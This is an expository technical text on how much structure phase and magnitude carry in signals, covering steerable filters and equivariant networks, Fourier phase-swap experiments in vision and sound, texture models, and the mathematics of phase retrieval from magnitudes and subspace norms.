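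Group theory describes what these cases have in common. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all rotations of an image about a point. A subspace is closed under the group if every transformation $T$ turns each pattern in the subspace into another pattern in the subspace. If $T$ also preserves lengths, it can only rotate or reflect the subspace, and patterns perpendicular to the subspace stay perpendicular to it. The projection $z$ of an input $x$ therefore satisfies

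$$z(Tx) = R_T\, z(x), \qquad \|z(Tx)\| = \|z(x)\|,$$

where the orthogonal matrix $R_T$ depends only on the transformation. The norm is invariant, and the direction is equivariant.

When the group consists of image rotations, the subspace splits into perpendicular lines and planes. Rotating the image by $\theta$ leaves the coordinates along the lines unchanged and turns the projection onto each plane by $m\theta$, where $m$ is the plane's angular frequency.

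The direction of a projection within its subspace can describe shape as well as pose. The three basis filters for the second derivative span a line with frequency 0 and a plane with frequency 2. If the projection is viewed as a point on a globe whose axis is that line, rotating the image changes the point's longitude but not its latitude. The latitude depends on the relative strength of the round and elongated parts of the pattern, so it can distinguish a dot from a line in the image. Reading out only the norm discards both the longitude, which describes pose, and the latitude, which describes shape.

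### Conditions for reading an angle

Even in a plane, the angle of a projection describes a variable such as orientation only under certain conditions. First, the plane must be closed under the transformation that changes the variable. The plane spanned by a Gabor quadrature pair is roughly closed under sliding the stripes but not under rotating them, so the angle of a projection onto it gives the stripes' phase but not their orientation.

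The projection must also come from a single instance of the feature, because the outputs of the derivative pair are linear, so the projections of two overlapping edges add.

| Input | Projection | Norm | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | (5, 0) | 5 | 0° |
| Horizontal edge | (0, 5) | 5 | 90° |
| Both edges, crossing | (5, 5) | 7.1 | 45° |
| Both, with the horizontal edge's contrast reversed | (5, −5) | 7.1 | −45° |

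For the crossing edges, the pair gives the same outputs as for a single diagonal edge that isn't in the image. This error can't be detected from the norm, which is larger than for either edge alone.

Freeman estimates orientation in a way that fails more safely. He measures the energy $E$ of a quadrature pair as a function of the filters' orientation and writes it as

$$E(\theta) = C_1 + C_2\cos 2\theta + C_3\sin 2\theta + \dots$$

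The vector $(C_2, C_3)$ has an angle twice the dominant orientation, and its length is the strength of that orientation. Because the angle is doubled, two perpendicular lines of equal strength produce opposite vectors, which cancel. The method found no dominant orientation at the intersections in a test image, so it at least didn't give a false one.

Recovering both orientations takes more angular frequencies, and therefore a larger subspace. Freeman used the fourth derivative of a Gaussian and its quadrature partner, and obtained a separate energy peak for each line of a cross. Perona's elongated filter also gave two peaks where edges met in a T-junction.

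As with two stripe widths, the energy of two crossing lines is the sum of their separate energies plus a term that depends on the difference between their phases. This term alternates between positive and negative across the image, while the separate energies vary slowly, so Freeman removes most of the term by blurring the energy over neighboring positions. Blurring lets him use fewer basis filters, but separating two lines with similar orientations requires blurring over a large area, which makes their positions less certain.

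Finally, the angle must be measured from an origin. For the derivative pair, the image's own axes provide one. The basis of a subspace learned by ISA is arbitrary, so an angle of 53 degrees can't be interpreted until someone measures the angle for an input with a known pose. Even with an origin, the rotation is ambiguous in a plane with frequency 2, because rotating the image by 53 or by 233 degrees turns the projection by the same 106 degrees.

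These conditions also apply inside trained networks, for example to the weekday circle in GPT-2 or to a subspace for curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. In such networks, researchers must work out from examples which transformation the angle follows and where its zero point lies.

### The relative angle between two frequencies

A pattern usually has components at several angular frequencies. Consider

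$$f(\phi) = \cos(\phi - a) + \cos(2\phi - b).$$

Its projections onto the planes for frequencies 1 and 2 both have norm 1, and their angles are $a$ and $b$. Rotating the pattern by $\theta$ adds $\theta$ to $a$ and $2\theta$ to $b$, so $2a - b$ is invariant although neither angle is.

| $a$ and $b$ | Norms | $2a - b$ | Highest value of $f$ | Lowest value of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 0° | 1 and 1 | 0° | 2.00 | −1.13 |
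| 30° and 60° | 1 and 1 | 0° | 2.00 | −1.13 |
| 0° and 90° | 1 and 1 | −90° | 1.76 | −1.76 |
| 0° and 180° | 1 and 1 | −180° | 1.13 | −2.00 |

The first two patterns are the same shape, rotated by 30 degrees. The other two are different shapes, because their highest values differ, which no rotation can cause. Yet the norms are identical in all four rows. Taking the norm of each plane separately removes the pose, as intended, but also removes the relative angle, which is part of the shape.

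A product can preserve the relative angle. If the two projections are complex numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$, then $z_1^2\,\overline{z_2}$ has the angle $2a - b$, in which the effects of rotation cancel. Products like this make up the bispectrum, one way to build invariants that keep more of the shape.

Brown, Exarchakis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classification*, use a bispectrum to study simulated images of galaxies that have merged. The angle from which a telescope sees a galaxy contains no information about the merger, so they want features that ignore rotation. They found that wavelet scattering, which repeatedly filters an image and takes magnitudes, worked well for deciding whether a galaxy had merged. They added the bispectrum to estimate when the merger happened and the ratio of the two masses. Its estimates were uncertain by about 0.66 billion years for the time and a factor of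 about two for the mass ratio. They write that their method doesn't discard phase information, though strictly it keeps relative phases and drops the overall phase.

### Networks built from steerable features

A neural network can keep the angles through many layers and remove the pose only at the end. In *Harmonic Networks*, Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016) restrict every filter to the form $R(r)\,e^{i(m\phi+\beta)}$, where the network learns the radial profile $R$ and the offset $\beta$. Rotating a patch by $\theta$ multiplies the filter's complex output by $e^{im\theta}$. The network keeps outputs with different values of $m$ in separate streams, because their sum would not rotate at a single rate.

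The usual nonlinearity, which sets negative numbers to zero, would break this pattern if the network applied it to each coordinate. Worrall and colleagues apply it to the norm instead and leave the direction alone:

$$z \;\mapsto\; \max(0,\ \|z\| + b)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}.$$

With a negative $b$, a short projection becomes zero and a long one becomes shorter without changing direction. A gate instead multiplies the projection by a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from a separate, rotation-invariant feature. The gate can depend on other things in the image besides the projection's length.

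In *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, Weiler and Cesa (2019) compared 57 networks with roughly equal numbers of parameters on handwritten digits. The table gives some of the error rates for randomly rotated digits.

| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 2.87% |
| Angular frequencies up to 3, threshold on the norm | 1.38% |
| Angular frequencies up to 3, gates | 1.04% |
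| 16 orientations, keeping only the maximum after each layer | 0.90% |
| 16 orientations, kept until the last layer | 0.82% |

Gates did better than thresholds on the norm. *3D Steerable CNNs* (2018) also reports a preference for gates on volumetric data, where networks with norm thresholds tended to learn more slowly. Keeping all 16 orientations also did slightly better than discarding orientation at every layer. But keeping the maximum together with its angle gave an error of 1.07%, worse than keeping the maximum alone. On upright digits, the error was 0.78% with the angle and 0.93% without it, so keeping a single angle per feature does not always help.

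Franzen and Wand (2021), in *Nonlinearities in Steerable SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs*, point out that operating on the norm alone is a weakness because the network never processes the angles nonlinearly. They treat a feature's angular frequency components as describing one function on a circle. Their network evaluates this function at many angles, applies an ordinary nonlinearity at each, and converts the result back into frequency components, which lets the frequencies interact. For example, squaring $\cos\phi$ gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos 2\phi$, and the network can combine the new frequency-2 term with an existing frequency-2 component in a way that depends on their relative angle.

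The error on rotated digits fell from 0.98% with the norm-only rule to 0.685% with the new one, using nearly the same architecture and number of parameters. A polynomial of degree two reached 0.69%. All three networks took norms after their last steerable layer, so the improvement came from letting the frequencies interact before that point.

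## How much of a signal's structure does phase carry?

A Fourier transform projects an image onto planes like the one spanned by a quadrature pair. Each plane is spanned by a cosine and a sine of the same frequency that extend across the full image. The length of the image's projection onto a plane is the Fourier magnitude, or amplitude, and the projection's angle within the plane is the Fourier phase. Discarding the phases therefore leaves only the length of each projection.

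### Swapping the phases of two images

In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) took two images and combined the magnitudes of each with the phases of the other. Each resulting image looked like the one that supplied its phases. Piotrowski and Campbell gave a similar demonstration in 1982.

When Oppenheim and Lim kept an image's phases and set every magnitude to one, many of its features were still easy to identify, though the background looked noisy. The picture looked more natural when they used the average magnitudes of five unrelated images instead. Keeping the magnitudes and setting every phase to zero destroyed the picture, leaving what Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) describe as a small bright region on a dark background. This is expected because every cosine then peaks at the same point.

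Sound behaves in much the same way. The spoken sentence "Line up at the screen door" stayed intelligible with only its phases, but not with only its magnitudes. R. Srinivasan had reported a similar result in crystallography in 1961. When he combined the phases of one crystal structure with the magnitudes of another, the peaks of the resulting map lay closer to the atoms of the structure that supplied the phases.

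### Why the result resembles the source of the phases

Phase determines where the components of a signal line up. Suppose you add 100 cosines of different frequencies, each with amplitude 1. If they all peak at the same point, the sum there is 100. If their phases are random, the typical size of the sum is about 7 everywhere. The magnitudes and the total energy are the same in both cases, but only the first signal has a sharp feature. An edge also requires many components to line up at one place.

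The other reason is that natural images have similar magnitudes. *Phase noise and the classification of natural images* (Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner, 2006) explains that magnitude in natural scenes falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency. Exchanging the magnitudes of two photographs therefore changes them less than exchanging their phases.

There is also a purely mathematical reason, which applies even to images without edges. If two images with mean zero have magnitudes $A_k$ and $B_k$ and their phases differ by $\delta_k$, the correlation between their pixels is

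$$r = \frac{\sum_k A_k B_k \cos\delta_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k A_k^2\,\sum_k B_k^2}}.$$

A hybrid image has the same phases as one of its sources, so the cosine of every phase difference between them is 1. Magnitudes are never negative, so all the terms in their correlation add up. Between the hybrid and the other source, the magnitudes match, but the cosines are positive about as often as negative, so the terms tend to cancel. For a hybrid of two random noise patterns with the same average spectrum, the correlation is about 0.79 with the source of the phases and about zero with the source of the magnitudes. The result of a swap is therefore partly a consequence of how magnitudes and phases combine, so only some of it is evidence about edges or vision.

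In many cases the phases also determine the magnitudes. For a signal with two samples, 3 and 4, the Fourier transform at a quarter of a cycle per sample has a real part of 3 and an imaginary part of −4. Its phase is therefore −53 degrees, which gives the ratio of the samples. In general, each known phase gives one linear equation for the samples. Oppenheim and Lim explain that $N - 1$ phases fix a signal of $N$ samples up to its overall scale, unless the signal contains a symmetric factor, such as a symmetric blur. They recovered a 128-by-128-pixel picture from its phases by repeatedly restoring the known phases and setting everything outside the picture's borders to zero. After 50 rounds the result looked identical to the original, though they warn that the method may be sensitive to errors in the phases.

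### How precise do the phases have to be?

Recognition doesn't require accurate phases. Piotrowski and Campbell found that people could still recognize natural images after the phases were severely rounded. Rounding every phase to the nearest of four values causes errors of at most 45 degrees, and by the formula above, the correlation with the original is still about 0.90.

Wichmann and colleagues added a random error to each phase and left the magnitudes unchanged. They showed 13 people two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds and asked which one contained an animal. With errors of up to 90 degrees in either direction, nearly all the answers were correct. Errors of up to 120 degrees lower the correlation to about 0.41, but people were still right at least 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An image with completely random phases is impossible to recognize.

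Phase errors also reduce the contrast of edges. To test whether this explained the mistakes, Wichmann and colleagues showed the original photographs with their contrast lowered to match. People did better with these than with the photographs containing phase errors, so breaking up the edges made the task harder than the loss of contrast alone did.

The visibility of a phase error depends on the image. Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000), in *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, blended the center of an altered photograph into the original. With errors about as large as those from rounding phases to four values, the altered area was invisible in one photograph and obvious in another. The change in kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are very large, predicted people's sensitivity fairly well. Before measuring kurtosis, they gave all frequencies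 equal magnitude so that only the phases affected it. Natural images then always had positive kurtosis, while images with random phases had almost none.

### When magnitudes matter more

The swap gives a different result when the two spectra have little in common. In the extreme case, one image is a single grating. If you combine its magnitudes with the phases of a photograph, only one component has a nonzero magnitude, so the result is the same grating in a different position, and the photograph is not visible.

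Less extreme patterns show the same tendency. According to the documentation for *Amplitude swapping*, a demonstration in the ImagePhaseCongruency software, magnitudes can dominate for textures whose energy is concentrated at a few frequencies. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* (2022) applies the swap to symmetric and random dot patterns. Phase carries most of the structure of mirror-symmetric patterns and of a pattern made of one block repeated once. With more repeats, the structure becomes easier to see in the image that has the pattern's magnitudes. Thomson and colleagues also cite work by Tadmor and Tolhurst (1993), among others, as evidence that the balance between magnitude and phase varies from image to image.

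Oppenheim and Lim's counterexample in sound is a sentence followed by a strong click and then the same sentence backward. This signal is symmetric around the click, so its phases are all zero apart from the effect of the click's timing. A version that keeps only the phases therefore contains the click and no speech. A steady vowel also becomes unrecognizable when only its phases are kept, because its identity depends on which frequencies are strong.

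Magnitudes can also indicate what kind of scene a photograph shows. *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization* (Loschky and Larson, 2008) discusses a 2001 model by Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba that sorted photographs into eight kinds of scene. The model was right 86% of the time using magnitudes without location information and 92% of the time with it, compared with 12.5% by chance. The evidence that people use magnitudes this way is mixed. In one experiment, briefly seeing a related scene sped up people's judgments by only 15 to 18 milliseconds, whether or not the scene's phases were random.

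Amplitude and phase can also affect how unpleasant a picture is. According to *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (2026), hybrid images show that in some cases the discomfort comes mainly from the amplitudes. But scrambling the phases while keeping the amplitudes the same can remove the disgust some people feel at clusters of holes.

### Swaps in small patches

A Fourier component covers the whole image, so its magnitude gives no information about position. An energy unit has a limited receptive field, so a strong response means that something is in that area. To see how much this matters, Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991) divided images into patches and, within each patch, combined the magnitudes from one image with the phases from another (*The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude in patchwise image reconstruction*). The result again looked like the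 image that supplied the phases when the patches were large, but like the image that supplied the magnitudes when they were small enough.

Suppose an image is 256 pixels wide and each patch is 16 pixels wide. If one patch has large magnitudes for vertical stripes, there is probably a vertical edge somewhere in that patch. The patches together give a rough map of the edges, and the local phases only refine it. Morgan and colleagues call the positions of the patches "local sign" and argue that phase dominates the global transform because nothing else there indicates position. They checked that the average brightness of each patch, which counts as a magnitude, did not explain the whole result. Blurring the images beforehand made the magnitudes even more dominant, perhaps because it left less detail within each patch.

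Losing global Fourier phase is therefore different from losing the phase that an energy unit discards. The swap with whole images greatly exaggerates what a population of complex cells would lose, because the cells' magnitudes still indicate roughly where things are. Oppenheim and Lim make the same point about speech. Phase matters a great deal over a whole sentence but is relatively unimportant within short windows, since the order of the windows already gives the order of the sounds.

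Local phase can matter, however. An experiment published by SPIE used overlapping local filters instead of separate patches. The researchers combined the magnitudes and phases of low and high frequencies from two to four different images, then asked people how much each image contributed to the result. Local magnitude was important, but local phase could be equally important and sometimes dominated. The two experiments divided their images differently, and the importance of local phase probably depends on that choice.

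### Sharp edges and blur

Local phases are more informative in combination than one at a time. Wang and Simoncelli (2003), in *Local Phase Coherence and the Perception of Blur*, study how they relate to each other near an edge. They filter the image with quadrature pairs of several sizes. If a sharp edge is at $x_0$, the phase at a nearby position $p$ for filters of relative size $s$ is approximately

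$$\Phi(s, p) = \frac{\omega\,(p - x_0)}{s} - 90°,$$

where $\omega$ is the rate at which phase changes with position for the smallest filters. The table uses a rate of 40 degrees per pixel.

| Distance from the edge | Phase at size 1 | Phase at size 2 | Phase at size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | −90° | −90° | −90° |
| 1 pixel | −50° | −70° | −80° |
| 2 pixels | −10° | −50° | −70° |

All the filters have the same phase at the edge, and away from it their phases spread apart at rates that depend on the filters' sizes. The phases of the larger filters therefore predict those of the smaller ones. Wang and Simoncelli tested such predictions on 1,000 sharp photographs. The predictions worked well, especially where the filters responded strongly, but became less accurate when the photographs were blurred.

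Blurring an image with a smooth, symmetric filter leaves its global Fourier phases unchanged, but it can change the phase of a small local filter's response away from an edge. The local filter responds to a range of frequencies, and blurring weakens the higher ones most. The response then comes mainly from the lower end of the range, so its phase changes more slowly with distance from the edge. In the table, blurring would leave the first row the same and move the entries for the smallest filters in the other rows toward −90 degrees. Phases would still agree at the edge, so a measure of that agreement alone can't detect the blur.

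An earlier draft by Wang and Simoncelli included a more direct comparison. They reduced the energy of a sharp portrait of Einstein at each scale to match a blurred copy, and raised the energy of the blurred copy to match the original. The first picture looked much sharper than the second, although its fine detail had less energy. They concluded that local phase matters more than energy in the perception of blur. The published version leaves out the portrait and offers phase only as an alternative explanation, so it remains open whether people use phase to detect blur.

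### Textures

Matching Fourier magnitudes isn't enough to make two textures look the same, even though the exact positions of the elements matter little in textures such as bark or gravel. The vision researcher Bela Julesz once proposed that people can't tell two textures apart at a glance if they have the same statistics for pairs of pixels. He and his colleagues later disproved this by constructing pairs of textures that had the same pair statistics but looked clearly different. Those statistics determine the average squared Fourier magnitudes, so the textures in each pair had the same averages too.

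Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, test such ideas by making new textures. They measure a set of statistics in a sample, then adjust random noise until its statistics match. If the result looks different from the sample, the set is missing something. Their set includes correlations between the outputs of local filters, correlations between the magnitudes of those outputs, and a statistic that relates the phases at neighboring scales.

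The last of these doubles the phase $a$ of a coarse filter before comparing it with the phase $b$ of a filter half its size. As with the patterns of spokes, the difference $2a - b$ doesn't change when the pattern moves. In every row of the table for the sharp edge, it is −90 degrees for sizes 2 and 1. It would be 90 degrees for an edge with its light and dark sides exchanged, 0 for a thin light line and 180 for a thin dark one. Energies aren't enough to distinguish all four patterns, because reversing a pattern's contrast leaves every energy the same.

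Portilla and Simoncelli removed each group of statistics in turn and found that, each time, at least one texture in their collection could no longer be synthesized correctly. One of these groups describes relations between local phases, so those relations are necessary for some textures, though not all.

### Convolutional networks

Trained networks don't necessarily rely on phase as people do. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the phases of a revolver image with the magnitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image. People still saw a revolver, but a convolutional network classified the result as a jigsaw puzzle. The paper shows several more cases in which the network's answer follows the magnitudes, but these are selected examples, so they don't establish how often this happens.

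In a broader test with a similar result, Chen and colleagues trained networks on small photographs from CIFAR-10 after removing different ranges of frequencies from the magnitudes, the phases or both. Accuracy varied more with changes to the magnitudes than with changes to the phases, though the networks used both.

The researchers then tried to change this by training on swapped images. Each combined the phases of one training photograph with the magnitudes of another and kept the label of the first. On photographs with noise and other common forms of damage, the error rate averaged over four network designs was 29.0% with standard training and 19.7% with swapped images. It fell to 10.0% when they added a second kind of swap, between two altered versions of the same photograph. Some of that further gain probably comes from the alterations, since AugMix, an existing method that mixes altered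 versions of an image without swapping phases, reached about 12.5%.

The dependence on magnitudes thus comes at least partly from training, and it may be different in newer vision models. The swapped images also differ from ordinary photographs in other ways, such as their noisy backgrounds, which could affect a network even if it uses phase well in normal images.

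## Can a signal be recovered from magnitudes alone?

An energy unit outputs the length of a projection and discards its direction. But a visual system or an autoencoder has many units whose subspaces can overlap, so one unit's output may provide information about a direction that another discards. Together, the outputs might determine the input up to an overall sign. They can't determine the sign because $x$ and $-x$ have equally long projections onto every subspace.

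Mathematicians call this problem phase retrieval. The name comes from fields such as X-ray crystallography, where detectors record the magnitudes of a wave but not its phases.

### Orthogonal subspaces

If the subspaces are orthogonal, the norms of the projections don't constrain their directions within the subspaces. Suppose two perpendicular planes span a four-dimensional space, and an input's projections onto them have norms 5 and 2. The first projection can be anywhere on a circle of radius 5, and the second can independently be anywhere on a circle of radius 2. In general, the inputs with the same norms form a product of spheres, one for each subspace.

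In independent subspace analysis, the 40 four-dimensional subspaces are orthogonal after whitening, and the norms of the projections onto them reduce 160 numbers to 40. Smaller subspaces lose less, but even one-dimensional ones don't determine the signal if they are orthogonal. *On phase and norm retrieval by subspaces* (2026) points out that the magnitudes from an orthonormal basis give a signal's length but not the signal itself. With $d$ coordinates, up to $2^d$ combinations of signs remain possible.

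Fourier magnitudes have the same weakness. Oppenheim and Lim could recover a picture from its phases because they knew where its borders were. *Phase retrieval for the Cauchy wavelet transform* (Mallat and Waldspurger, 2014) recounts older proofs that knowing the borders is generally not enough to recover a one-dimensional signal from its magnitudes. For example, the signals (1, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 3) both have the squared magnitude $62 + 70\cos\omega + 12\cos 2\omega$ at every frequency $\omega$, though neither is a shifted or reversed copy of the other.

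### A third filter in the plane

Redundant filters can make up for the lost signs. The points (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same coordinate magnitudes, 3 and 4. Adding a third filter along the diagonal, $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, distinguishes them, because its output has magnitude $7/\sqrt2 \approx 4.95$ for (3, 4) and $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ for (3, −4).

This works everywhere in the plane, because the squared output of the diagonal filter is

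$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)^2 = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + x_1x_2.$$

The other two magnitudes give the squares, so the remaining term shows whether the coordinates have the same sign. If the signed outputs were available, the third filter would add no information.

### How many magnitudes are enough?

In 2006 Radu Balan, Peter Casazza and Dan Edidin found the exact condition for recovering a real signal, up to sign, from the magnitudes of the outputs of single filters. However you divide the filters into two sets, at least one set must span the whole space. This condition is called the complement property, and *Saving phase* (Bandeira, Cahill and colleagues, 2013) gives a short proof of the result.

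Suppose neither set spans the space. Then some nonzero vector $u$ is perpendicular to every filter in one set, and some nonzero $v$ to every filter in the other. Each filter therefore responds to at most one of $u$ and $v$, so $u + v$ and $u - v$ produce the same magnitudes. If the only filters are the two axes of the plane, $u = (3, 0)$ and $v = (0, 4)$ give the pair (3, 4) and (3, −4).

Conversely, suppose that $x$ and $y$ produce the same magnitudes. Each filter's outputs for $x$ and $y$ are then either equal or opposite. The vector $x - y$ is perpendicular to the set of filters with equal outputs, and $x + y$ is perpendicular to the set with opposite outputs. The vector perpendicular to whichever set spans the space must be zero, so $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$.

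This condition determines how many filters are needed. You can divide $2d - 2$ filters into two sets of $d - 1$, neither of which can span $d$ dimensions. With $2d - 1$ filters, one set always has at least $d$, and any $d$ generic filters span the space. "Generic" means that filters drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability one.

Signals with complex entries need more measurements. Multiplying such a signal by any complex number of length one leaves its magnitudes unchanged, so recovery is possible only up to this overall phase. The complement property is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Conca, Edidin, Hering and Vinzant prove in *An algebraic characterization of injectivity in phase retrieval* (2013) that $4d - 4$ generic measurements are enough. Bandeira and colleagues had conjectured that fewer are never enough, but Vinzant (2015), in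 *A small frame and a certificate of its injectivity*, found 11 vectors that work in four dimensions, where the formula gives 12.

The complex case is closely related to quadrature pairs. *Associating vectors in C^n with rank 2 projections in R^{2n}* (2017) treats each complex measurement vector as a plane in a real space with twice as many dimensions, so the magnitude of the measurement is the length of the signal's projection onto that plane.

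Bandeira and colleagues also found that the magnitudes of a set of complex measurements determine every signal exactly when their phases determine every signal up to scale, with phases half a turn apart treated as the same. So even though phase matters more in image-swapping experiments, magnitudes don't always contain too little information to recover a signal.

### Norms of whole subspaces

*Phase Retrieval By Projections* (Cahill, Casazza and colleagues, 2013) shows that $2d - 1$ subspaces can be enough to recover a signal from the norms of its projections, whatever the subspaces' dimensions. Larger subspaces therefore don't have to mean more measurements, even though a single norm seems to give less information about a projection onto a plane, where a whole circle of points has a given length, than about one onto a line, where only two points do. Recovery depends on how many inputs agree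 with all the norms at once.

Their construction is easy to follow in three dimensions. Measure the energies of an input in the three planes spanned by pairs of axes:

$$E_{12} = x_1^2 + x_2^2, \qquad E_{13} = x_1^2 + x_3^2, \qquad E_{23} = x_2^2 + x_3^2.$$

Then $x_1^2 = \tfrac12(E_{12} + E_{13} - E_{23})$, and similar formulas give the other squares. For the input (1, 2, 3), the energies are 5, 10 and 13, which give the squares 1, 4 and 9. Two more filters, perpendicular to each other and in generic directions, determine the signs. This takes five measurements in total, or $2 \times 3 - 1$.

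Cahill and colleagues also extend the complement property to subspaces. The filters must have the property for every choice of orthonormal basis within each subspace, because two projections of equal length always have coordinates that differ at most in sign in some basis. For example, in the basis along their sum and difference, (5, 0) and (3, 4) have coordinates (4.47, 2.24) and (4.47, −2.24).

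An equivalent test comes from Edidin (2015), in *Projections and Phase retrieval*. Let $P_i x$ be the projection of $x$ onto subspace $i$. The norms determine every input up to sign if and only if, for every nonzero $x$, the vectors $P_1x, \dots, P_Nx$ span the whole space. If they don't, some nonzero $y$ is perpendicular to all of them, and

$$\|P_i(x \pm y)\|^2 = \|P_ix\|^2 + \|P_iy\|^2 \pm 2\,P_ix \cdot y.$$

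The last term is zero for every subspace, so $x + y$ and $x - y$ have the same norms. This failure is unavoidable with fewer subspaces than dimensions, because there are too few projections to span the space.

Edidin used the test to prove that $2d - 1$ generic subspaces are enough, so the subspaces don't need the special structure of the earlier construction.

| Signal and measurements | Generic number that is enough | Can fewer be enough? |
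|---|---|---|
| Real, single filters | $2d - 1$ | No |
| Real, norms of subspaces | $2d - 1$ | Sometimes, such as 6 planes when $d = 4$ |
| Complex, single filters | $4d - 4$ | Sometimes, such as 11 when $d = 4$ |

Edidin proved that fewer than $2d - 1$ subspaces can't work if $d$ is one more than a power of two. The exact minimum in other dimensions is harder to find. *Phase retrieval by projections in R^n requires 2n-2 projections* (2020) attempts to prove a general lower bound, but its title includes a note that the proof has a gap.

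Recovery depends on the arrangement of the subspaces as well as their number. Cahill and colleagues describe five subspaces of three-dimensional space that allow recovery, although their orthogonal complements don't. The complements include two perpendicular lines and the plane that contains both. The energy in the plane is the sum of the energies along the two lines, so the complements' five norms provide only four independent measurements.

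### Inverting a pooling layer

In *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, Joan Bruna, Arthur Szlam and Yann LeCun apply these ideas to neural networks. They describe the norm of a pool as "what" is in the input and the direction as "where" it is, or more generally its pose. In these terms, phase retrieval means that we can recover "where" from enough overlapping measurements of "what".

Bruna and colleagues prove that $2d - 1$ random pools are enough to recover a signal from $L_2$ pooling, and $4d$ from pooling by the sum of absolute values or by the maximum. These counts don't depend on the size of the pools. If you knew which filter gave the maximum in each pool, recovery from max pooling would reduce to recovery from single filters. The proof has to allow for different filters giving the maximum, and Bruna and colleagues think the resulting condition is probably stricter than necessary.

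Their experiments used pools of two filters and an older method called alternating minimization. Starting from a guess, the program repeats two steps:

1. Compute the guess's filter outputs and rescale each pool to the measured norm, keeping its direction.
2. Find the signal whose filter outputs are closest to the rescaled ones, and use it as the next guess.

Each round takes little compute, but the method can converge to a wrong answer. To get a good starting point, the researchers found the ten training examples with the most similar pooled outputs and took their principal component.

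For handwritten digits reduced to 100 dimensions, this gave exact reconstruction from 130 pools. For image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 330 pools gave an average score of 0.97, where the score is the squared cosine of the angle between the recovered and original patches. A general method that couldn't use training examples scored only 0.48 on the digits and 0.39 on the patches with the same numbers of pools.

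Both experiments used fewer pools than the theorem requires, which is 199 for the digits and 511 for the patches. The results are consistent with the theorem because it covers every possible signal, while digits and photographs occupy a small part of the space. Knowing which inputs are likely can therefore make up for some of the missing measurements. The three kinds of pooling were about equally hard to invert, though Bruna and colleagues caution that a different algorithm might change this result.

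Other algorithms come with recovery guarantees but need more computation. PhaseLift searches for the matrix $X = xx^\top$ instead of the signal $x$. The energy of a filter output is $w^\top X w$, which is linear in $X$, so the problem becomes convex and standard solvers can handle it. But for a patch of 256 pixels, $X$ has 32,896 distinct entries. The original guarantee needed a number of random measurements proportional to $d \log d$, and later work removed the logarithm. A polarization method computes the relative phases of selected pairs of measurements, and also uses about $d \log d$ measurements.

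### Unique but unstable

Even when the magnitudes determine the input, small errors in them may lead to a very different answer. In the plane, suppose the third filter is 1 degree from the first axis instead of 45. Its output is 3.07 for (3, 4) and 2.93 for (3, −4). The magnitudes still differ, but an error of 0.07 is now enough to confuse the two points, which are 6 apart even if you ignore the overall sign.

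A useful measure of stability is the smallest possible ratio of the difference between two lists of magnitudes to the distance between the signals, up to sign. For single filters, Balan and Yang Wang found an exact formula for this ratio:

$$L = \min_S \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}^2(A_S) + \sigma_{\min}^2(A_{S^c})}.$$

Here $S$ is a set of filters and $S^c$ is the rest. The quantity $\sigma_{\min}(A_S)$ is the smallest total response, measured as a root sum of squares, that the filters in $S$ give to any signal of length one. It is zero exactly when they don't span the space, so $L$ is positive if and only if the filters have the complement property. *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* extends the formula to $L_2$ pooling by also taking the minimum over all orthonormal bases of each subspace. The resulting guarantee can't be stronger than the one for the magnitudes of all the separate coordinates.

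Three papers from 2026 show how unstable the minimum number of measurements is. Shmalo (2026), in *Extreme least singular values of Gaussian row submatrices*, proved that with $2d - 1$ random Gaussian filters, $L$ shrinks roughly as $4^{-d}$. Häggblom (2026), in *Gaussian Critical-Threshold Instability in Real Phase Retrieval*, located it more precisely, near

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d\,\binom{2d-1}{d}}.$$

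This is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for 10 dimensions and $3 \times 10^{-12}$ for 20, though the theorem allows for factors that change more slowly than exponentially. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose $d$ filters from $2d - 1$. Any one set of $d$ random filters is unlikely to come very close to missing a direction, but there are so many sets that the worst one does.

Wen, Häggblom and Yang (2026) proved in *Universality of smallest singular values of random row submatrices* that with $r$ extra filters, the worst-case amplification of errors still grows exponentially with the dimension $d$, roughly as $4^{d/(r+1)}$. Each added dimension multiplies it by about 4 with no extra filters, 2 with one and 1.41 with three. Their result also covers many random filters that aren't Gaussian.

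The exponential growth stops if the number of filters is a fixed multiple of $d$ greater than two. Bandeira and colleagues derived an upper bound for this case that holds with high probability when the number of Gaussian filters is large. The values in the table come from their formula.

| Filters per dimension | Bound on error amplification | Relative error from 0.1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2,008 | no useful limit |
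| 3 | 291 | at most 29% |
| 4 | 92 | at most 9% |
| 10 | 30 | at most 3% |

These limits apply to the worst possible signal and noise, so typical errors may be much smaller. However, *The Condition Number in Phase Retrieval from Intensity Measurements* (2025) proves that squared magnitudes can never preserve all distances between signals, even up to a common scale, whereas many linear measurements can.

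### Pieces that are far apart

Filters in vision and hearing are usually local, which makes recovery less stable than with random filters that cover the whole signal. Suppose an image contains one bar on the left and another on the right, with nothing between them. Reversing the contrast of only the right bar changes the image a lot, but all the magnitudes stay the same because each local filter responds to at most one of the bars. If $u$ is the left bar and $v$ is the right bar, the two images are the pair $u + v$ and $u - v$ from the complement property.

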